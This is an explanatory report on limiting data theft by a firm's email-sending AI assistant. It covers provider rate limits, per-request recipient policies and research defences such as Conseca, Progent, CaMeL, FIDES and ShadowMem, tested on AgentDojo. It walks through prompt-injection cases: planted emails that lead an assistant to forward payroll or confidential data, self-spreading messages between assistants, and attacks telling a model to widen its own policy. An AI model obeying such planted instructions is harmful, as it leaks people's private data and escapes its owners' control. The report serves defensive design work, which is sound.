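A rate limit can stop an attacker from taking a whole mailbox, but the first message still gets through, and one message can contain Northfield's entire payroll summary. The limit applies regardless of recipient, so it still helps when an attacker can read a permitted address or channel.

### What mail providers limit

Software can limit the number of messages per hour, the recipients per message, the different outside recipients per day, or the size of each message. Limits on recipients can hinder a spammer, who needs many of them, but they don't stop someone from stealing payroll data by sending it to a single address.

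Microsoft's *Exchange Online limits* and Google's page for Workspace administrators give these limits for a single user on a paid plan:

| What the provider limits | Exchange Online | Gmail |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 30 a minute | 2,000 a day |
| Recipients per message | Up to 1,000; an administrator can lower this | 2,000, of whom at most 500 can be external |
| Recipients per day, counting repeats | 10,000 | 10,000, of whom at most 3,000 can be external |
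| Different external recipients per day | No separate limit | 2,000 |
| Size | 35 MB per message by default; an administrator can choose 1 to 150 MB | 25 MB of text and attachments; up to 50 MB on the web with Enterprise Plus |

Most of these limits are meant to prevent spam and server overload. Microsoft says that its sending limits combat spam and mass-mailing worms, and that its size limits keep large messages from blocking other mail. Google says its limits are meant to keep systems healthy and accounts safe. A thief who sends a few emails to one address would probably never reach the limits on messages or recipients.

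The recipient limits also have gaps. Microsoft counts a group in the firm's directory as one recipient, although a group can have up to 100,000 members. If Northfield limited its assistant to one recipient per message, the assistant could still email the whole staff through a group. A wrapper should count the group's members instead. Gmail has a separate allowance of 10,000 automatically forwarded messages, which don't count towards the daily limit. A forwarding rule can therefore keep copying mail after the user has reached that limit.

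### The limit that Microsoft cancelled

Microsoft planned to limit each Exchange Online mailbox to 2,000 external recipients in 24 hours, but the limit never took effect. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026), the company proposed it in April 2024, meant to introduce it in January 2025, and postponed it to April 2026 after customers objected. On 6 January, Microsoft's *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) announced that the company had cancelled the limit "indefinitely at this time".

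Cancelling the limit makes little difference to the theft of a payroll file. Microsoft intended the limit to reduce unfair use and abuse of its service, and a thief who sent the file to one address would have used only one of the 2,000 recipients allowed.

Microsoft still limits how many external recipients a whole organisation can email in a day. Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026) gives the standard formula, where N is the number of email licences the organisation has bought:

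daily limit = 500 × N^0.7 + 9,500

With 200 licences, Northfield could email about 29,900 external recipients a day. Microsoft is cutting the limit for trial accounts from 5,000 to 500 and expects to finish by the end of November 2026. New organisations will get 10% of the standard limit for their first 30 days and 25% for the next 30.

An attacker could use these limits to disrupt a firm. If Northfield's assistant used up the organisation's allowance, Exchange would block everyone's external mail until the total for the past 24 hours fell. A Gmail user who reaches a limit may be unable to send new messages for up to 24 hours, so if the assistant shares the finance manager's mailbox, a flood of automatic messages could stop her from sending mail for a day. A lower cap that applies only to the assistant prevents this.

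### A lower cap for the assistant

Nylas suggests capping how many emails an assistant can send from each mailbox, for example at 50 an hour. The cap is meant to stop a loop, such as two automatic systems answering each other, before it floods someone's inbox. Exchange's limit of 30 messages a minute would allow 1,800 an hour, 36 times as many.

Administrators can also set lower limits in Exchange. Tenable's *2.1.15 (L1) Ensure outbound anti-spam message limits are in place* recommends limiting each user to 500 external and 1,000 internal recipients an hour, and 1,000 recipients a day, and blocking accounts that exceed any of these limits. This is meant to contain compromised accounts that send unusually large amounts of mail. The limits leave room for a busy employee, but most assistants could manage with far fewer recipients. Nylas estimates that most internal assistants have a legitimate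 reason to email fewer than 20 addresses, though it gives no data for this.

If an hourly limit of 50 messages resets at ten o'clock, an assistant can send 50 at 9:59 and another 50 at 10:00. A rolling limit, which counts the messages sent in the previous 60 minutes, prevents this. The assistant can still send all 50 within a minute, so a firm that wants to prevent bursts also needs a per-minute limit.

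Northfield should apply one cap across all its assistants and sending tools. Otherwise, ten assistants each limited to 50 messages an hour could together send 500, and an assistant that reached its email limit could keep sending through Slack or calendar invitations.

An assistant may send several messages in one run, so limiting how often it runs doesn't limit how much it sends. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that scheduled tasks can run at most once an hour. But since August, Plus and Pro users have also been able to create tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, so an outsider can trigger one by sending mail. ChatGPT still pauses before any action that requires the user's approval.

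### How much can leave before someone notices

Let r be the number of messages the assistant may send in an hour, s the largest permitted size of a message, and t the number of hours before someone stops it. The maximum loss L is then:

L = r × s × t

Suppose an attack begins when the finance manager goes home and a colleague stops it eight hours later. The eight hours is only an assumption. Detection could take minutes, but the espionage group that copied mail with a Google Workspace rule went unnoticed for over a year. With t = 8, different caps give these results:

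| Messages an hour | Largest message | Messages in eight hours | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 MB, with attachments | 400 | 8 GB |
| 50 | 20 KB of plain text | 400 | 8 MB |
| 1 | 20 MB, with attachments | 8 | 160 MB |
| 1 | 20 KB of plain text | 8 | 160 KB |

Limiting the assistant to short plain-text messages reduces the maximum loss by a factor of 1,000. Cutting the rate from 50 messages an hour to one reduces it by a factor of 50 and would make many assistants useless.

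If the firm relied on the providers' limits alone, it could lose much more data. Gmail allows 2,000 messages a day, which could carry 50 GB at 25 MB each. Exchange allows 10,000 recipients a day, so an attacker could send 10,000 messages with one recipient each, or 350 GB at 35 MB each. The actual total would be closer to 260 GB, because attachments grow by about a third when they leave Microsoft's systems. Microsoft's larger plans allow 100 GB in a user's main mailbox, so an attacker could take everything in it without exceeding a provider limit. With 20 MB messages, Nylas's cap would hold the loss to 8 GB in the same eight hours.

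But none of the caps in the table would protect the payroll. If Northfield has 200 employees and each entry takes 50 characters for a name, job and salary, the summary is 10,000 characters, or about 10 KB, which fills half of one plain-text message. Even the strictest cap lets that message through, because it is the first of the hour.

The formula also understates the loss when someone reacts quickly. If a colleague notices after six minutes, t is 0.1, so at 50 messages an hour the formula gives a loss of five messages. But the assistant could send all 50 in the first minute, making the loss ten times as large. Rounding t up to the next whole hour is safer for an hourly limit without a separate per-minute limit.

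### Why attachments matter

In the table, an attachment counts as a larger message, but attachments also make theft easier. To steal data in plain text, the model has to write out every line, and may shorten the material or make mistakes. With an attachment, it may only have to name the file, and the software then adds an exact copy, including any pages or hidden spreadsheet columns the model never read.

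Attachments are harder to inspect too. Exchange's mail flow rules examine only the first 1 MB of text extracted from each attachment, so a rule that looks for salary data could miss any that appears later in a long file. A reviewer approving an email can read a short message in full, but probably won't open a 300-page attachment.

An assistant that mostly answers questions and arranges meetings can do without attachments. The 20 KB limit is also generous for this work, since it allows about 3,000 words of English. But the finance manager regularly sends invoices as PDFs. Her assistant could write the email and save it as a draft, leaving her to attach the invoice. If that took too long, the software could let the assistant attach files she had selected.

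A size limit doesn't help if the assistant can share a file through a link. In Outlook on the web, Microsoft allows OneDrive attachments of up to 2 GB, far above the usual limit on email size. The email can be tiny because the file stays in OneDrive. The firm also has to restrict the assistant's file-sharing tools, or treat a link as if the email contained the whole file.

#### Can ChatGPT send attachments?

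When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's email-sending feature in June 2026, it couldn't attach files. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer checked a text-only email and clicked "Allow" to send it from a connected mailbox, but ChatGPT couldn't add a file. iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT’s new send email feature* recommended the feature for messages that don't need attachments.

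This was probably still true in late October. OpenAI announced email sending in its release notes on 8 June, and no later entry up to 30 October mentions attachments on outgoing mail. But OpenAI may have added them without announcing it, so an administrator should check by asking ChatGPT to email a harmless file to an address the firm controls.

Northfield shouldn't rely on the missing feature for security. OpenAI could add it at any time, and ChatGPT can already put the payroll in the body of an email. Since September, people have also been able to share files with chosen recipients from ChatGPT's Library, which stores uploaded and generated files. The administrator should check whether an assistant can share files this way too, and whether it could attach a file by opening a webmail site in a browser.

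### Messages that spread from one assistant to another

A rate limit is more useful against a planted email that contains instructions for an assistant to send copies of it to other people, whose assistants might then do the same. This attack requires many messages, so it is much closer to the mass-mailing worms that Microsoft's limits target.

Suppose each misled assistant sends copies to n new people before someone stops it, and each copy has a probability p of misleading the recipient's assistant. On average, each misled assistant then misleads n × p others. The outbreak tends to die out if this number is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1.

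Anthropic's test results for Claude Opus 5 give a single attempt a 0.2% chance of success. If that also held for these emails, and everyone had a similar assistant, the limits would have these effects:

- With 50 recipients an hour for eight hours, n is 400 and n × p is 0.8. The outbreak would probably die out.
- With Exchange's limit of 10,000 recipients a day, n × p could reach 20, and the outbreak could grow very quickly.

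A weaker model needs a much lower cap. If 5% of the copies succeeded, each assistant would have to stop before it reached 20 people. Slower detection would also increase n, the number of people each assistant reaches, because the assistant could keep sending messages every hour.

The cap has to count recipients to have this effect. If it counts only messages, an assistant can put hundreds of people on each message and reach the provider's daily limit within an hour. A rule allowing only internal recipients would also help by keeping the outbreak inside one firm.

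### Using the limit as an alarm

A rate limit slows the loss but doesn't stop it, so reaching the limit should alert someone who can stop the assistant. Some provider limits only delay messages. When a user exceeds Exchange's limit of 30 messages a minute, for example, Exchange normally holds the extra messages and sends them in the following minutes. The stolen data would still get out a little later, and the user might not notice.

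The assistant's wrapper should instead refuse further messages until someone has reviewed what the assistant sent. The wrapper can also send an alert before the assistant reaches the cap. If Northfield's assistant normally sends ten emails a day, 20 in an hour is suspicious, even though it is well below Nylas's example. The alert should go somewhere the assistant can't read or delete it.

A patient attacker can stay below both the alarm and the cap. At one 20 MB message an hour, an assistant would send 14.4 GB in 30 days, more than the 8 GB it could send in eight hours at the full rate. Northfield can make this harder by also limiting the total data the assistant sends each day and each month. Those totals should include messages to permitted colleagues, since an attacker may be reading one of their mailboxes.

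## Can the permitted recipients be worked out from the user's request?

A fixed list of recipients is too wide for most tasks and too narrow for some. Suppose Northfield's finance manager writes to 40 people in a typical month, and all 40 are on her assistant's allowlist. When she asks the assistant to send an invoice to one of them, permission to email the other 39 is useful only to an attacker. But when she hires a new auditor and asks the assistant to write to him, the list blocks the email.

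Software can instead work out the permitted recipients from each request. If the finance manager asks for a summary of her new mail, the assistant doesn't need to send anything, so the software can block every email, even one to a colleague. *Sapien* (2026) makes the same point about payments. A payment may be what the user wants if she asked for refunds, but it is theft if she only asked for a summary of her inbox, so no fixed rule suits both requests.

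The software has to set the permitted recipients before the model reads any mail. A planted email can still mislead the model afterwards, but it can't add a permitted recipient. The software can safely base the rule on the finance manager's request as long as she hasn't pasted in text that someone else wrote.

### Conseca: a new policy for every task

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a prototype from Google that works like this:

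1. The user makes a request.
2. A language model separate from the assistant reads the request, the descriptions of the available tools, and whatever else the developer has marked as trusted, such as colleagues' addresses. It doesn't see the text of any email.
3. This model writes a policy. For each tool, the policy gives whether the assistant may use it, which values its arguments may have, and the reason.
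4. The assistant starts work. Ordinary code compares each proposed tool call with the policy, then either runs the call or returns the reason for refusing it.

In one example, a user called Alice asks the assistant to answer any urgent work emails. The policy lets the assistant send an email only if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address matches a pattern for work.com, and the subject contains "urgent". It doesn't let the assistant delete anything.

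The example also shows how a generated policy can go wrong. According to the written reason, the recipient must be one of the work users on Alice's list, but the pattern accepts any address at work.com. It also doesn't seem to require the address to end there, so it would probably accept a longer domain that begins with work.com. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the reasons match the rules, but a user who read only the reason would miss both faults.

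The prototype was tested with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20 office tasks that involved files and email. The assistant completed an average of 14 tasks without a policy and 12 with Conseca. It completed none with a fixed policy that blocked every change, because every task required a change.

The security test used a planted email in which an employee asked for all mail about urgent security vulnerabilities to go to his work.com address. Without a policy, the assistant forwarded the mail even when the user had only asked it to categorise her emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the assistant to do whatever her urgent emails requested. A rule allowing mail only to internal addresses would have allowed the forwarding every time, since the employee had one. The result is promising, but it comes from a single planted email in an invented mailbox.

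The exception is a real weakness. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the similar example of a user who asks the assistant to do the tasks in her manager's email. The design withholds the email from the model that writes the policy, so that model can't base the policy on those tasks.

### Progent: limits that can change during a task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that can revise its policy as the assistant learns more. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. If Northfield's finance manager asked the assistant to email Ana, a colleague, the rule for the recipient could be:

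allow send_email when to = ana@northfield.example

Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. Cc and Bcc need conditions of their own.

The policy can change during the task:

1. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. After a tool call, a model may propose a new policy based on what the tool returned, which could include a planted email.
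3. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical statements, compares the new policy with the old one.
4. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. A firm can have a person decide, or set Progent to refuse or accept all such changes.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent changes P to P′ without approval only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

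*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results may lead Progent to relax its policy. The solver's comparison stops Progent from doing this silently, but it doesn't help if the user approves whatever appears on the screen.

A change that makes the policy stricter can also be harmful if someone has already approved too many recipients. Suppose the finance manager lets the assistant email anyone at Northfield while it works out who needs a document. A planted email then leads the model to restrict the rule to Priya's compromised account. The solver accepts this change because the new rule allows fewer recipients than the old one. Priya's account was already permitted, but it is now the only one the assistant can email.

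### CaMeL and FIDES: tracking where an address came from

Conseca and Progent check the address in a tool call but don't record where the model got it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps this record. As Tsai and Bagdasarian describe it, a model that never sees untrusted text writes a program in a limited form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from untrusted sources. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the interpreter also tracks how values depend on one another and checks the policies at each tool call. For email, a policy could require the recipient to come from the user's request and refuse an address extracted from a message.

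*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tracks who may read each piece of data. FIDES labels each piece "trusted" or "untrusted" and attaches the set of people who may read it. When the assistant combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any piece is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result.

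For example, the finance manager, the head of personnel and the managing director may read Northfield's payroll, and the finance manager and Priya may read a supplier's quote. If the assistant writes a message using both documents, only the finance manager may read it.

FIDES can apply two rules to an email:

- **The trust rule.** The decision to send the email and the recipient's address must both come from trusted data. The text of the message may come from untrusted data, such as a web page.
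- **The reader rule.** Everyone who will be able to read the message must be entitled to the data in it. If R is the set of readers and S is the set of people who may read the data, R ⊆ S.

The trust rule would make an ordinary assistant nearly useless for email. Once the model had read one message from an outsider, everything it proposed would count as untrusted, so it couldn't send anything.

FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. That model receives only a variable name, such as "email 1 body", which it can pass to a tool without receiving the contents. If the task requires a summary, a separate model with no tools writes one and stores it in another variable. If the next step depends on what the text says, the separate model can give the planning model a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. Such a short answer leaves almost no room for planted instructions.

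### How the designs did in tests

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of four simulated workplaces. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. One workplace has email, a calendar and file storage, and the others cover banking, travel and Slack. In an example from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a user asks the assistant to summarise unread emails and forward them to a team leader, while an attacker plants an instruction to send calendar events to an outside server. After each run, code checks the outcome, for example whether the assistant sent an email, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

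Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent set to accept every policy change, which simulated a careless user. The assistant still completed about as many tasks as without it. With only the initial policy, which the model wrote before reading any mail, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every request to expand it, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

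Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and with o1, an early reasoning model. Without any rules, an ordinary assistant using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attacks. With the rules on, none succeeded against the ordinary assistant or FIDES. That count excludes attacks that only changed the text of an answer, which the rules aren't designed to prevent.

Since the rules stopped the attacks even without FIDES, its main benefit is that the assistant can do more work while they are on. The effect is clear in the workplace that includes email:

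| Assistant | Tasks completed with GPT-4o | Tasks completed with o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without rules | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0% | 48.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 64.5% |

With o1, the protection lowered completion by only 5.5 percentage points. But in the Slack workplace, completion fell from 87.6% for an ordinary assistant without rules to 54.3% for FIDES with them. The difference is probably due to the kind of task. Costa and colleagues classify about 43% of the Slack tasks as requiring the assistant to choose its next step from what it has read, compared with only 5% of the email tasks (two out of 40). A real mailbox probably has more requests of this kind, so a firm should expect a larger drop in completion than in the email tests.

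These tests date from 2025 and used models that are now old. Newer models resist more attacks without help, and the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 suggests they would also work better within the rules.

The choice of attacks is a bigger reason for caution. *AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks designed to get past Progent, including one that told the model to update the policy and allow every tool. These raised the success rate only slightly, but Shi and colleagues were testing their own defence with attacks they chose. The 26.67% success rate that Wu and colleagues measured against Progent is probably more relevant to an email assistant, because they wrote their attack for mailboxes.

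### "Send this to Ana"

Suppose the finance manager has a supplier's quote open and asks her assistant to "send this to Ana". The software can decide who may receive it before the model reads the quote:

1. It identifies "this" as the open quote and looks Ana up in Northfield's staff directory. If there are two Anas, it asks which one.
2. It makes ana@northfield.example the only permitted recipient and the quote the only permitted attachment.
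3. The model reads the quote, which may contain planted instructions, and writes a short message.
4. Code checks that Ana is the only recipient in To, Cc, Bcc and the envelope, then sends the email.

If the quote contains instructions to send a copy to the supplier, the check blocks the message. Conseca, Progent, CaMeL and FIDES can all handle this request, because all the necessary information is in the request or the directory.

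Outsiders must not be able to change the directory. Many mail programs save senders' names and addresses, so an attacker could call himself Ana and appear in the finance manager's contacts.

A rule can also be too strict for such an ordinary request. In *ToolFence* (2026), a model reviews any permission that the existing rules don't cover. It can approve a value such as a recipient only if the value appears word for word in the user's request or comes from a tool named in the request. "Send this to Ana" contains no address and doesn't mention the staff directory, so a reviewer that applied this rule literally would refuse permission. A developer can avoid this by approving the directory as a source in advance.

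Restricting the recipient to Ana doesn't restrict what the email contains, so instructions planted in the quote could still lead the assistant to find the payroll summary and paste it in. This request doesn't require a search, so the software can turn off the assistant's search tool until the assistant has sent the email. FIDES's reader rule would also block the email, because Ana isn't allowed to read the payroll summary.

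### "Reply to whoever asked for the figures"

Suppose the finance manager tells the assistant to "reply to whoever asked for the figures". Ana, who is entitled to the quarterly figures, asked for them on Monday. On Tuesday an outsider wrote, "Could you send me the figures, please?"

The outsider asked for the figures, so he fits the finance manager's description as well as Ana does. His email contains no instructions for the assistant and doesn't impersonate anyone, so even a model that recognised every planted instruction could send him the figures. The finance manager's request makes the recipient depend on what is in her mailbox, and anyone can add to that by emailing her.

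A policy written before the assistant reads any mail has to be either too strict or too loose here. If it allows no recipients, Ana gets no answer. If it allows anyone who has written in, the outsider can get the figures.

FIDES could also make the wrong choice, depending on its settings. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues required an email to meet only one of their two rules. Either every reader had to be entitled to the data, or the decision to send the email had to come from trusted data. For the second rule, they didn't check where the recipient's address came from.

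With that setting, the planning model could ask the separate model who wanted the figures, receive the answer in a variable, and send the email without ever seeing the address. The decision to send would count as trusted because it followed from the finance manager's request. The three options would have these results:

| Who asked for the figures | Trust rule | Reader rule | Looser rule from the tests |
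|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| An attacker using Priya's account | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| An outsider | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |

Only the reader rule gives the right answer each time. It can be applied without knowing in advance who will ask, but Northfield has to keep a record of who may see the figures.

If there is no such record, the simplest solution is to ask the finance manager. The software can show her the full address and the message containing that person's request, and let her approve this one email. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a similar design for programming assistants. The design sets permissions before the model reads any untrusted text, and only the user can grant more later.

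The software can also narrow the options before the model chooses a recipient. It could collect the senders' addresses, remove anyone who fails the mail server's forgery checks or isn't on the finance team, and let the model choose from the rest. If Ana is the only person left, no planted email can change the recipient. If several colleagues are left, an attacker might influence which of them gets the figures, but couldn't add an outsider.

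Other designs from 2026 solve parts of the problem. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system in which a developer chooses which data fields to trust and requires the recipient argument to come from one of them. The developer could trust the sender's address recorded by the mail server but not an address in the body of an email. If the body then gave a different address for the figures, the software would refuse to send them there. But it would allow the outsider's own address, because he did send the email.

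In *PACE* (2026), the software derives each permission from the user's request alone, and nothing the model writes can widen it. A permission can also have an expiry time and a budget. With a budget of one email for this request, the assistant couldn't answer both Ana and the outsider, but it might still answer the wrong one.

Some useful rules depend on what happened earlier in the task. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of allowing a reply only if the sender asked for one. Conseca can't enforce this rule because it checks each action separately. *Sapien* describes policies that can span several steps, which could probably enforce it. The rule would prevent unsolicited emails, but it would still allow a reply to the outsider, who asked for one.

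### Asking a model to judge the email

A firm could instead have a second language model judge whether each proposed email makes sense. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, called ShadowMem. After each step, a small model updates its notes on anything relevant to security, such as what the user wants and whether a file is confidential. Before the assistant acts, the same model reads the notes and approves or rejects the action.

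In one example, a dishonest user asks the assistant to find a strategy document, look up a contact at another company, and email the document to that contact. Each step is normal office work. The notes record that the document is confidential and that the contact is an outsider, and the model rejects the email. A policy based on the user's request wouldn't help, because it would permit the recipient the user named.

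Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem on attacks of this kind, with GPT-5.1 as the assistant. ShadowMem reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to 8.3%, while the assistant completed 17 of the 18 harmless tasks (94.4%). In a separate test with planted instructions, no attack succeeded and the assistant completed 73.0% of harmless tasks, about as many as without the defence.

The model needed training to do this. Before training, it stopped every attack only because it rejected everything, including all the harmless tasks.

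A model can also be misled. When the attackers knew how ShadowMem worked and tried to corrupt both the notes and the decision, their success rate rose to 12.5%. That is still low, but an attacker who can try repeatedly will probably succeed. If a rule permitted only Ana's address, the email would go only to Ana no matter how many times the attacker tried.

A firm can use both the rule and the model, as long as the model can block emails but can't approve any that the rule forbids. The rule then limits who can receive the email, and the model may detect a strange email to a permitted colleague. This adds some time and expense, since ShadowMem processes about 7,000 extra tokens (pieces of text) per task, and the model will sometimes block a legitimate email.

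### Which designs consider the final readers?

In the published examples, Conseca's and Progent's rules compare the recipient's address with a pattern or a fixed value, and neither system looks up who can read mail sent there. If the finance manager asked her assistant to write to support@northfield.example, both systems could correctly permit that address, and a customer could still read the message through the ticketing system.

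FIDES comes closest to considering the final readers, because its reader rule applies to everyone who can read the message. But Costa and colleagues worked out an email's readers from its sender and recipient addresses, and acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. With that method, the support mailbox counts as one reader.

Northfield could fix this by looking up the final readers of messages sent to each address and using them as R. The reader rule would then block the payroll summary if a customer could see the ticket. CaMeL would probably need the same information, since it checks its policies at the tool call.

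ShadowMem's model might detect that a recipient works for another company if the assistant has looked up the contact. It would have no information about a forwarding rule unless something in the task had revealed it. None of these designs would detect that an attacker had taken over Ana's account.
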